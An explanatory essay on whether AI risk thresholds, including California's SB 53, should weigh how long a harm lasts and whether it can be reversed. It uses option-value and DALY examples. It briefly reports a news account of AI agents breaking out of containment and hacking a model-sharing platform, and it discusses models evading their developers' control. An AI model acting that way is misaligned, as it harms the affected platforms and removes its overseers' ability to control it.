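# Duration and Reversibility of Harm in AI Risk Thresholds

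## What a risk threshold measures

A risk threshold is a limit on risk that a regulator or company sets in advance, and crossing it triggers a duty, a restriction or a halt. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and shipping have long used such limits, and since 2023 governments and companies have been trying to write comparable ones for artificial intelligence (AI). Most thresholds combine the probability of a harm within a stated period with its severity, meaning how bad it is and how many people it affects. Harms also differ in duration (how long they last) and reversibility (whether anyone can restore what was there before). A power cut ends when engineers restore the supply, but the extinction of a species is permanent. These differences are easy to overlook once people have reduced a harm to its probability and severity. Environmental law, medicine, insurance and AI policy treat duration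 and reversibility in different ways.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites limits of the usual form from two industries. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Where an industry has both an upper and a lower limit, operators whose risk falls between them must usually make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

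A probability of harm is hard to interpret without the period it covers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the pacing of AI development, converts a monthly hazard of 0.01 into a yearly probability. The hazard adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability that the event happens within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The period also determines which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year, but a group building a biological weapon may need several years, and its attack would then fall outside the threshold. The period is the time within which a harm must appear, while duration is how long the harm lasts. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of illness has the same period and probability whether the illness lasts a week or a lifetime.

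### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the word "threshold" covers at least three different measurements.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on frontier AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets a similar threshold at 10^25. Anyone with the training records can check this number, but it is only loosely linked to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that a compute limit can miss small models with dangerous abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large, harmless ones.

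A capability threshold describes something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators test for the ability, and if they find it, the developer must add safeguards before going further.

A risk threshold, in the strict sense, limits the harm itself. For example, it might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. This likelihood depends on how many people want to misuse the model, their access to it and the state of society's defences, as well as on the model's abilities.

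By 2024, AI companies had begun to publish capability thresholds but apparently no risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues proposed that year that risk thresholds be used to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk of, say, mass death from a biological attack is acceptable. Analysts would then build a risk model, which maps how an AI system's abilities could lead to those deaths, and use it to find the level of biological skill at which the estimated risk passes the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and developers would mostly rely on it in their daily decisions. This approach lets people settle what is acceptable before they have a product to defend, and hold different dangers to the same standard. The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there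 are few past incidents to learn from and a company facing a hard limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers still mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, and that these thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. The company had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not attached a probability to any specific risk. There is also no agreed method for assessing risk. Jackson,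 Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that SB 53, the EU's rules and the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave open how to do them.

If analysts derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold that ignores the duration and reversibility of harm, the capability threshold will have the same gap. For example, if the risk threshold measures harm only in deaths and dollars, analysts will list abilities that could cause many deaths or large financial losses, but may leave out an ability that could do smaller but permanent damage.

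### Combining probability and severity

The simplest tool for combining probability and severity is the risk matrix, a grid with one on each axis. An assessor places each harm in a cell, which gives its risk level. In the small invented example below, severity is total damage over time.

| Probability per year | Under $10 million | $10 million to $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
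| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

The other common tool is expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose a cyberattack has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and would do $500 million of damage. The expected harm is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million a year. A second attack, with a 20% chance and $50 million of damage, has the same expected harm. But the first falls in a "medium" cell of the matrix and the second in a "high" one, so the choice of tool affects which risk gets attention.

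The 2% attack could shut a port for three months, with the closure and repairs costing $500 million, after which shipping returns to normal. It could instead destroy the only copy of a scientific archive that its owners value at $500 million. Both versions have an expected harm of $10 million a year and fall in the same cell, so neither tool shows that only the loss of the archive is permanent.

Working models of AI risk have more terms but the same structure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each route of attack as

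E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. They then subtract the harm to be expected without AI. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts a year at a 1% success rate and $2 million per success come to $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the total becomes $60 million, of which AI has added $40 million.

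Duration and reversibility could enter this formula only through h, so whether they are counted depends on the unit analysts choose for it. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use dollars. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including direct losses, response costs and spending on defence. The estimate excludes intellectual property theft and damage to reputation because these are hard to measure. It therefore omits some irreversible harm, since the theft of a design cannot be undone.

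Regulators sometimes deliberately depart from plain expected harm. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, allows an accident with 10 deaths a probability of one in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths the limit is one in 10 million, and for 1,000 deaths it is one in a billion. Each tenfold rise in deaths requires a hundredfold cut in probability, though a tenfold cut would be enough to keep expected deaths constant. The Dutch authorities are stricter than that because they are especially averse to large accidents. Here the extra strictness applies to the size of the harm, but it shows that a threshold can give a feature of harm more weight than simple multiplication would.

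Koessler and colleagues briefly suggest something similar for permanence. They write that it seems prudent to keep a larger margin of safety the more consequential and irreversible the harm is, for example a larger one for deaths than for injuries. They don't quantify the margin. Because a death is both worse than most injuries and less reversible, it is also unclear from their example which of these differences justifies the larger margin.

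### A limit in deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, states a limit in the usual units. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the capability thresholds they use to identify models that could pose such a risk.

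By the strict definition, this is only half a risk threshold, because it gives numbers for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". It also doesn't account for how long the harm lasts or whether anyone can repair it. A death and a serious injury from which the person fully recovers each count once towards the 50. The threshold adds damage to property and loss of property together, although an owner can often repair damaged property and may never recover lost property. An incident that does $1.1 billion of damage, all of it repaired within a month, exceeds the limit, while the permanent loss of something worth $900 million does not.

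California's SB 53 measured harm in people and dollars throughout its time in the legislature, although the number of people changed. An earlier Assembly committee analysis put that number at more than 100, and by September 2025 another Assembly analysis put it at 50. Both put the dollar figure at $1 billion. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures as SB 53, according to Anterola and colleagues, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists New York and Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 inspired. Researchers use the same units on a larger scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that pooled the judgements of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the panel put the probability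 of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10%.

One argument for keeping the current definition is that officials can count casualties and estimate damage soon after an incident, but may need years to learn whether a harm is permanent. Monetary estimates also partly reflect how long harm lasts, because damage that takes longer to repair tends to cost more. But this works only for things that have a price and an owner, and the choice of units affects which incidents the state learns about. In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that agents built by OpenAI had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the statute, loss of control over a model is reportable in its own right only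 if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Four ways to use a further property of harm

Lawmakers could write duration or reversibility into a rule in four ways, which also work for any other property of harm.

1. They can absorb the property into the severity level. On a five-point scale, for instance, an injury that heals might score 3 and a permanent disability 4. The assessor still enters one number in the matrix, which keeps the procedure simple. The drawback is that a reader who sees a 4 cannot tell whether the harm is permanent or merely widespread, or how much extra weight permanence received.

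2. They can assess the property as its own criterion, on a separate axis. Two harms of equal severity may then face different limits. US oil and gas facilities already work under a rule of this kind, though for another property: Koessler and colleagues note that stricter risk thresholds apply where the people exposed are in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Someone has to decide how much stricter the limit should be, and defend the figure.

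3. They can make the property an entry condition, so that the rule does not apply at all to harms without it. The words "single incident" do this in SB 53. A billion dollars of damage from one attack counts, and a billion dollars spread over a thousand unconnected attacks does not. An entry condition is easy to state, but it creates a cliff edge, and people on either side of it will argue about which side they are on.

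4. They can let the property change the response or the deadline while the limit stays where it is. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident under SB 53, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A legislature could in the same way require a repair plan for reversible damage and an immediate halt where the damage would be permanent.

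A rule can combine these. California's legislators used the third for single incidents and the fourth for imminent danger, but neither for duration or reversibility.

When two harms are equally likely and equally severe, whether the longer or irreversible one should meet a stricter limit depends partly on what "severity" means. If it means how bad things are at the worst moment, the longer harm does more damage in total, and a threshold that ignores duration understates that damage. If severity means the total harm over time, it already includes duration, and a further penalty for duration counts the same suffering twice unless it has a separate justification. Reversibility is harder to account for this way, because two harms can add up to the same total even if people could have cut only one of them short.

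## How duration and reversibility differ

Latency is the time between the cause of a harm and its beginning, and duration is the time between its beginning and its end, if it ends. Someone who breathes in asbestos fibres at 25 may develop mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, at 60 and be ill for a year. The latency is 35 years and the duration is one year. Analysts measure the duration of the harm, not of the event that caused it. If a chemical spill takes an hour and the river stays toxic for five years, the duration is five years.

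Duration is how long a harm actually lasts, while reversibility is whether people could restore the state before the harm, how soon and at what cost. For example, a polluted river might stay toxic for five years even though the company could have cleaned it within one year for $30 million. An observer can measure duration afterwards, but a judgement about reversibility also depends on technology, money and who has to do the repairs. A wealthy city may be able to clean up poisoned soil when a poor village cannot.

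Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. Hardly any physical process is fully reversible, so the thermodynamic sense would cover trivial losses as well as serious ones. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, similarly points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows. The medical sense is narrower. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that the lost function will not come back. An economist who calls an investment irreversible usually means that the investor cannot recover the money, which may harm nobody. The medical sense fits risk thresholds most closely because it concerns the return of a state that people value.

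In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which these terms play a substantial part and found that about three-quarters never define them. They also found that scientists use "irreversible" in two ways. Some mean that a change cannot be reversed within a period that people care about, such as a century, while others mean a final event, such as extinction, that cannot be reversed on any timescale.

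*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance. The scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end.

### Stopping, restoring, replacing and compensating

People may say they have undone a harm after any of four acts. Suppose a factory's tank leaks solvent into a town's only well. The company can stop the harm from growing by sealing the tank. It can restore the groundwater by pumping and filtering it until it is as clean as before. It can replace the lost supply by piping in water from a reservoir, or compensate the residents by paying them. Only restoring the groundwater reverses the harm, because the well stays poisoned if the company does only the other three.

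Ross and Woodward (2022), in *Irreversible (One-hit) and Reversible (Sustaining) Causation*, call a causal relation reversible when undoing the cause undoes the effect, as when someone switches off a lamp and the light goes out. Such a cause sustains its effect, whereas other causes act once and the effect persists without them. For example, heavy smoking for five years may cause lung cancer that quitting for five years will not cure.

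Ross and Woodward also count a broken bone as a case of irreversible causation, because putting the fallen bookshelf back in place does not mend the bone of the person it hit. But the bone can heal through other processes, so the harm is reversible in the sense that matters for risk thresholds. A burnt letter is different, because nobody can in practice rebuild it from the smoke and ash.

The usual response to crossing a threshold is to halt the activity, which restores the earlier state only if the harm depended on the activity continuing. Closing an airport ends the noise for its neighbours, but closing a chemical plant does not heal the workers it has injured. Analysts can also overlook a harm that outlasts its cause. Ross and Woodward describe a hypothetical area where wages fall and fewer people marry. Attitudes to marriage then change, so the marriage rate does not recover when wages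 do. An ordinary regression equation relates the outcome only to the current level of the cause, so an analyst who fitted one to data from the whole period might find almost no correlation and wrongly conclude that wages never affected marriage.

For Verbruggen, whether a replacement is good enough depends on how much weight people give to a thing's strict identity relative to its function. A new warehouse can do everything the burnt one did. A replica of a burnt medieval church can hold the same services, but some parishioners will feel they have lost the church for good.

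Compensation is a fallback for harm that nobody can reverse. Bergen (2017), in the doctoral thesis *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for responsible experiments with new technology. Van de Poel asks for harm to be reversible or, where that is impossible, for compensation. A threshold should distinguish compensation from reversal. If regulators treated every harm that a company had paid for as reversed, a rich enough company could do permanent damage and still stay within the limit.

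### Irreversible decisions and irreversible harms

A decision may be easy to reverse even when its consequences are not. A government can quickly withdraw a hunting licence, but this will not bring back a species if hunters have already shot its last breeding pair. An irreversible decision can also lead to harm that is reversible. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces) cannot recall every copy, but if someone uses the model to knock a website offline, engineers may have the site running again the same day.

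Bergen explains that radioactive waste policy uses "reversibility" for the possibility of changing decisions while a storage or disposal site is being developed, and "retrievability" for the possibility of getting the waste back out. He finds both terms too narrow for judging a whole technology, so he sets two conditions. Society must be able to stop developing and deploying the technology, and it must be able to undo the undesirable outcomes. A country that closed all its reactors would meet only the first condition, because its waste would stay hazardous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle.

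The reversibility of a decision also changes over time. Bergen draws on David Collingridge's "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, society has the most power to change it but knows little about its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, change has become difficult. Verbruggen measures how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, and treats that cost as changing over time. Cancelling a power plant might cost $20 million at the planning stage and $2 billion halfway through construction.

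When harm has a long latency, a company may keep expanding a harmful product for years before anyone falls ill. Reversible decisions are therefore valuable, because officials can change them as they learn more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open in this way "option value". But revoking a decision next year can't undo irreversible harm that happens this year, so officials setting a threshold also have to consider whether the harm itself is reversible.

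### Eight criteria and six classes of risk

German researchers tried in the 1990s to assess duration and reversibility as separate properties of risk. Their scheme appeared in WBGU's *World in Transition* (1998), a report on global environmental risks from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government. Ortwin Renn, a member of the council, and Andreas Klinke, an associate researcher, were mainly responsible for the scheme. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, describe its eight criteria:

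- extent of damage, or severity
- probability of occurrence
- incertitude, meaning the uncertainty that remains after experts have estimated the probability
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, which is duration
- reversibility, with reforestation and the cleaning of water as examples of possible restoration
- delay effect, which is latency
- potential of mobilisation, meaning the social conflict and psychological reactions a risk provokes

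Klinke and Renn recommend different methods of assessment depending partly on how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed. In what they call the normal area, uncertainty is low and the possible damage is limited, reversible, and neither long-lasting nor widespread. They accept probability multiplied by damage as an adequate measure of these risks and advise weighing them against benefits in the ordinary way. Other risks may do global, irreversible damage that builds up over a long time. For these, they consider a simple balance of risks and benefits inadequate and recommend precaution. Assessors may therefore be able to rely on expected harm only when the harm would be short-lived and reversible.

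Klinke and Renn then sort the risks that are extreme on one or more criteria into six classes, which they name after figures from Greek mythology.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Other deciding criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low | High | None | Nuclear energy, dams |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | None | Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | None | Genetic engineering, BSE ("mad cow disease") |
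| Pandora's box | Uncertain | Uncertain | High persistency | Persistent organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Climate change |
| Medusa | Low | Low | High mobilisation | Electromagnetic fields |

Of Klinke and Renn's risk classes, only Pandora's box is defined by duration and reversibility. It covers damage that is widespread, persistent and irreversible, such as the damage from industrial chemicals that do not break down in the environment. Klinke and Renn add that compensation for it will hardly be possible. One likely reason is that the victims live all over the world and many are not yet born. Cassandra is defined by latency, the delay before the damage appears. People put off dealing with these risks because the damage is far in the future and they believe that someone will find a remedy first.

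Eight criteria could produce many classes, but Klinke and Renn explain that they kept only six because some criteria are "tightly coupled" in reality and other combinations have few or no real examples. They do not say which criteria are coupled, but the Pandora's box class combines duration and irreversibility, and their summary table identifies it only by "high persistency". No class covers damage that is long-lasting but reversible, or short-lived but irreversible. The loss of biological diversity is an example of the Cassandra class, so its classification reflects the delay before the damage, not the permanence of extinction. The scheme therefore supports listing duration and reversibility separately, but provides little evidence that they vary independently.

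Extra criteria also take up assessors' time. Klinke and Renn (2006), who present a later version of the scheme in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, ask whether agencies can cope with so many criteria under their deadlines. They keep all the criteria but sort risks into three "traffic light" areas to give managers simple rules to follow.

### Four cases

One criterion would be enough if the longest harms were always the least reversible. The four harms below test whether they are.

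| Harm | Duration | Can people restore the earlier state? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day power cut | Three days | Yes, quickly |
| Polluted aquifer | Thirty years, with treatment | Yes, slowly and at high cost |
| Leaked medical record | Between a few days and a lifetime | No |
| Extinct species | Unlimited | No, with present technology |

The power cut is short and reversible, since engineers reconnect the supply and daily life resumes. But if a patient who depends on a ventilator dies on the second day, that death is a separate and permanent harm. An assessor has to rate each harm separately, because a single rating for the power cut would miss the death. This also matters for AI law in Europe, where the European Commission has listed disruptions it regards as irreversible.

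Suppose a town's aquifer, the layer of rock or sediment that holds its groundwater, is polluted and takes thirty years to treat. The harm is reversible for the town, but some residents will die before the water is clean, so for them it lasts for the rest of their lives.

Extinction is both permanent and irreversible. But Buhr and colleagues point out that developers of "de-extinction" technologies claim they can overcome it, which suggests that some judgements of irreversibility depend on what people are able and willing to do.

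These three harms fit on a single scale that runs from three days through thirty years to forever, but the leaked record does not. Once strangers have read about a patient's illness, nobody can make them forget it or be sure of deleting every copy. Yet the patient may suffer for only a month, perhaps because nobody who matters to her sees the record or because she later decides to speak about the illness in public. Someone could object that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, and that it lasts forever. The case is therefore good evidence for separate criteria for duration and reversibility only if the harm consists of what the patient goes through.

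### Whether severity already includes duration

Critics of a separate axis for duration can point to the way health researchers measure disease. Their standard unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. For each death, they count the years that the person could otherwise have expected to live. For illness and injury, they multiply the number of cases by the duration in years and by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The total is

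DALYs = (deaths × years lost per death) + (cases × disability weight × duration)

Three invented outbreaks show how disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) already account for duration. In one, 10,000 people have a serious illness with a disability weight of 0.6 for a month, which gives 10,000 × 0.6 × 1/12, or 500 DALYs. In another, 500 people have mild hearing loss with a weight of 0.05 for twenty years, which also comes to 500. In the last, ten people die fifty years early, and the total is again 500. The hearing loss scores as high as the others only because it lasts so long. A regulator who added a penalty for its duration would count the same twenty years twice.

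This objection is correct wherever analysts add up harm over time, but it does not apply to a threshold that simply counts the injured, as California's SB 53 does. Suppose an incident injures 51 people, with a disability weight of 0.2. The harm is about 5 DALYs (51 × 0.2 × 0.5) if they all recover after six months and 408 DALYs if they live with their injuries for forty years, but the statute treats the two incidents alike.

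Lawmakers could correct this by measuring injuries in DALYs or by assessing duration on its own axis. Either would work, but they should not do both. DALYs are the neater solution for injuries and disease. Other harms have no accepted unit to multiply by the number of years, because there is no agreed figure for how bad it is to live for a year without free elections, or under an AI system that nobody controls. A separate axis for duration is more practical for these harms. The research organisation Apollo Research, for example, assesses loss of control on axes of severity and persistence.

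Adding up harm also requires a decision about how much distant years count. The first DALY studies, in the 1990s, discounted future years at 3% a year, a practice that the Global Burden of Disease study dropped in its 2010 edition. At that rate, a harm of one DALY a year that lasts for a century has a discounted total of

(1 − e^(−0.03 × 100)) / 0.03 ≈ 31.7

If the harm lasts for ever, the total is 1/0.03, or about 33.3, which is only 5% more. Without discounting, any permanent harm, however slight, has an infinite total and so outweighs every catastrophe that ends. A total can therefore include duration and still be a poor guide to permanent harm.

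Duration can be reported alongside the total without violating the double-counting objection, which only rules out giving duration extra weight when the total already includes it. A health ministry that knows only that an outbreak will cause 500 DALYs cannot tell whether to prepare hospital beds for a month or hearing clinics for twenty years.

### Whether irreversibility is only unlimited duration

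The argument for merging reversibility into duration is that only reversible harms end, so an estimate of duration already covers reversibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, similarly defines irreversibility by how long recovery takes. Buhr and colleagues quote the definitions from its last two major assessments. Both call a changed state irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than a reference period, which is the time the change took in the Fifth Assessment Report and "the time scale of interest" in the Sixth.

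These definitions can disagree. Suppose a spill poisons a lake in a day, and the lake recovers naturally in a month. The older definition, taken literally, makes the damage irreversible because recovery takes thirty times as long as the spill. Under the newer one, the damage is reversible if the period of interest is a century. Both definitions also leave out human repair. If contamination in an aquifer would take a thousand years to clear naturally, it would count as irreversible over a century even if engineers could remove it in thirty years. Leaving out repair is reasonable for scientists who study ice sheets, which nobody knows how to rebuild, but a regulator deciding whether to order a clean-up needs to know how long the clean-up would take.

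Some harms could be reversed but never are. Suppose a company abandons a mine, and acid water from it kills every fish in a nearby stream. Engineers could treat the water and restock the stream for $15 million, but the company is bankrupt and the state never pays. The stream may stay dead for as long as one that nobody could restore, so the two harms would have the same estimated duration. But money could still restore the stream near the mine, whereas only prevention could protect the other. Buhr and colleagues observe that calling an effect "irreversible" may reflect a decision that it is too costly to reverse. Used this way, the word wrongly suggests that reversal is physically impossible.

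Other harms are irreversible but do not last long. If a man of 88 permanently loses the sight in one eye and dies of something else three years later, his injury is irreversible but lasts only three years. A reversible injury can last longer, such as nerve damage from which a woman of 20 recovers fully after ten years. If "unlimited" means "for the rest of the person's life", an unlimited harm could last three years or seventy, and the term would no longer describe a length of time.

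A better defence is to estimate several durations for each harm, one for each level of effort that people might make to repair it. With invented figures, the estimates could look like this:

| Spending on restoration | Polluted aquifer | Extinct species |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 years | Unlimited |
| $20 million | 30 years | Unlimited |
| $80 million | 12 years | Unlimited |

Here reversibility is the extent to which effort shortens the harm. The aquifer damage is reversible because spending shortens it, and the extinction is irreversible because no amount of spending would. This defines reversibility in terms of duration, but it requires several duration estimates, one for each level of effort, and a threshold with a single entry for duration would contain only one of them. The estimates would also change with time, since solvent spreads through an aquifer and a later clean-up costs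 more. Verbruggen likewise treats the duration of impacts as only one of three variables behind reversibility, along with the cost of revoking the action and whether anything can substitute for the loss.

Judging reversibility separately will often change little, because many of the long-lasting harms that worry regulators are also hard to reverse. It makes a difference when people could repair a harm but may not, or when a harm that nobody can repair may end anyway. It also reveals assumptions that a single estimate would hide. Two analysts might agree about the chemistry of the abandoned mine, yet one might expect the harm to last five years and the other two hundred, because only the first expects the state to pay for the clean-up.

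## Why an irreversible harm might count for more than its size

Analysts who add up a harm over its whole duration have already counted much of what makes a permanent harm bad, so they need a separate reason to give it more weight. One reason economists suggest is that people who act irreversibly lose the chance to use what they learn later. Environmental philosophers suggest another reason, that some things are unique and irreplaceable.

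### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagine officials who must decide whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The argument for waiting has four premises:

- The officials do not yet know how much people will value the forest in future, or how much the timber will be worth.
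- They will know more later, whichever choice they make now.
- They cannot undo the logging, but they can still log a forest that they have preserved.
- When the news arrives, they will be free to act on it.

If all four hold, logging now has a hidden cost, because the officials can no longer respond to good news about the forest. Arrow and Fisher call this cost "quasi-option value", which many economists now shorten to "option value", and conclude that the officials should deduct it from the expected benefits of logging. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in the same year, in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

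Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let P be the value of the forest in the second period if it is still standing, and D its value if loggers have cleared it. Both are uncertain today. Then

Option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the officials can expect if they see P and D before choosing. The second is what they can expect if they have to choose on today's averages. The difference is never negative, because officials who receive news can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. It is zero if no possible news would change their minds. The officials don't need to be averse to risk for the argument to work. They only need to want the highest expected total.

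### A worked example

Suppose a company could deploy an AI system for two periods. The system yields 10 per period if it is safe and loses 20 per period if it is unsafe, and it has a 30% chance of being unsafe. At the end of period one, everyone learns whether the system is safe, even if the company hasn't deployed it. Without that knowledge, one period of deployment has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

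| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 7 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if unsafe | 1 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 8 |

If the company can withdraw the system, it should deploy at once. If it can't, it should wait.

Irreversible deployment would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Over both periods, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 20, or 14, and the expected harm is 0.3 × 40, or 12. These figures include the harm's full duration, so they don't underestimate its size. The test gives the wrong answer because it compares deploying now only with never deploying, and leaves out the better option of deploying later.

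The option value here is 6, since waiting is worth 7 to a company that will learn the truth and 1 to a company that will not. Economists who study business investment use a slightly different measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which comes to 5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two measures, which Fisher had argued are equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting, which here subtracts the 1 that the company gives up in the meantime.

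If p is the chance that the system in the example is unsafe, waiting is worth 10 − 10p. Deploying is worth 20 − 40p if the company can withdraw the system and 20 − 60p if it cannot. Deploying therefore beats waiting when p is below 33% in the reversible case and below 20% in the irreversible one. A regulator could justify a stricter limit on p for a system that cannot be withdrawn than for one that can, even if both do the same damage per period. The percentages depend on the invented payoffs, but the limit is lower in the irreversible case whenever the four premises hold and the news could change the decision.

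### When only deployment teaches anything

The example so far assumes that the company learns the truth whichever choice it makes. If instead nobody can tell whether the system is safe until people use it, a company that waits knows no more in period two than it did in period one. It then deploys at the same odds as before, so waiting is worth only 1. Irreversible deployment is still worth 2, so it is the better choice.

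It doesn't win because of what the company learns, since a company that cannot withdraw the system has no use for the news. It wins because two periods of a gamble with a positive expected value are worth more than one. The highest acceptable chance of harm changes too:

| | Waiting reveals the truth | Only deployment reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Company can withdraw the system | 33% | 50% |
| Company cannot withdraw it | 20% | 33% |

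If the company cannot learn by waiting, the case for delay is weaker, and the company may accept more risk in both reversible and irreversible deployment. For example, at a 40% chance of harm, it should deploy a system that it can withdraw, accepting an expected loss in period one to learn. But the risk limit is still stricter for irreversible deployment, so there is still a case for treating the two differently.

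A small trial may be better than either full deployment or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of firms adopting AI, compares those two options with a pilot, in which the firm pays a limited cost to learn and keeps the later decision open. In the example above, a contained trial that revealed the truth would be worth 7 minus its cost, so it would beat irreversible deployment if it cost less than 5.

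*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also warns that a step-by-step decision is an option in the economic sense only if the decision-maker has a credible right to choose later, a limit on the possible loss and a real decision still to make. A pilot fails this test if the firm's staff come to depend on the system so heavily that managers could never end the pilot. Losing control of an AI system would be a more serious failure, because people might then be unable to keep learning or to act on what they had learned.

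### Losses that nothing can replace

Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in a sense irreversible, so whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly people describe it. For example, a government can remove a highway, but it cannot change the fact that the highway was there in May.

Irreversibility alone does not justify special precautions. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly matters. Where a permanent harm does matter, its permanence may already be part of how serious it is, so an extra penalty for permanence could count it twice.

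Sunstein thinks two conceptions of irreversibility remain useful. He thinks option value best fits climate change and incommensurability best fits the extinction of species. Two goods are incommensurable when people do not value them in the same way or on the same scale. If tigers died out, a payment equal to everything people would have spent to save them would not make up for the loss, because people do not value tigers as a sum of money. The loss would be irreversible in the sense that tigers have no real substitute.

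This does not make tigers infinitely valuable, since people trade incommensurable goods against each other all the time. Parents take some precautions to protect their children but skip others, and nobody would pay an unlimited amount to keep a friendship. Sunstein claims that people who make such trades should understand what kind of thing they may lose.

The two conceptions apply to different cases. Option value depends on future information and can arise even when only money is at stake, as with a factory that its owner cannot resell. Incommensurability does not depend on information, since nothing could replace tigers if they went extinct, even if everyone already knew exactly how much tigers mattered to people.

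Incommensurability is harder to use when writing a threshold. Sunstein says that it does not suggest any particular approach, and it provides no equivalent of the 33% and 20% limits above. It is also too broad on its own, since even a child's drawing is unique. But it does explain why a threshold in dollars should not treat the loss of a unique archive like a port closure that costs the same. A regulator could list such losses separately, without putting a dollar value on their uniqueness.

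### Irreversible precautions and lost benefits

Precautions can be irreversible too. A power company that spends $1 billion on cleaner equipment cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. The OECD makes the same point about investments that have only one use, such as fishing fleets. A precaution may also create a new permanent risk. Sunstein gives the example of a country that burns less coal to protect the climate and relies more on nuclear power as a result.

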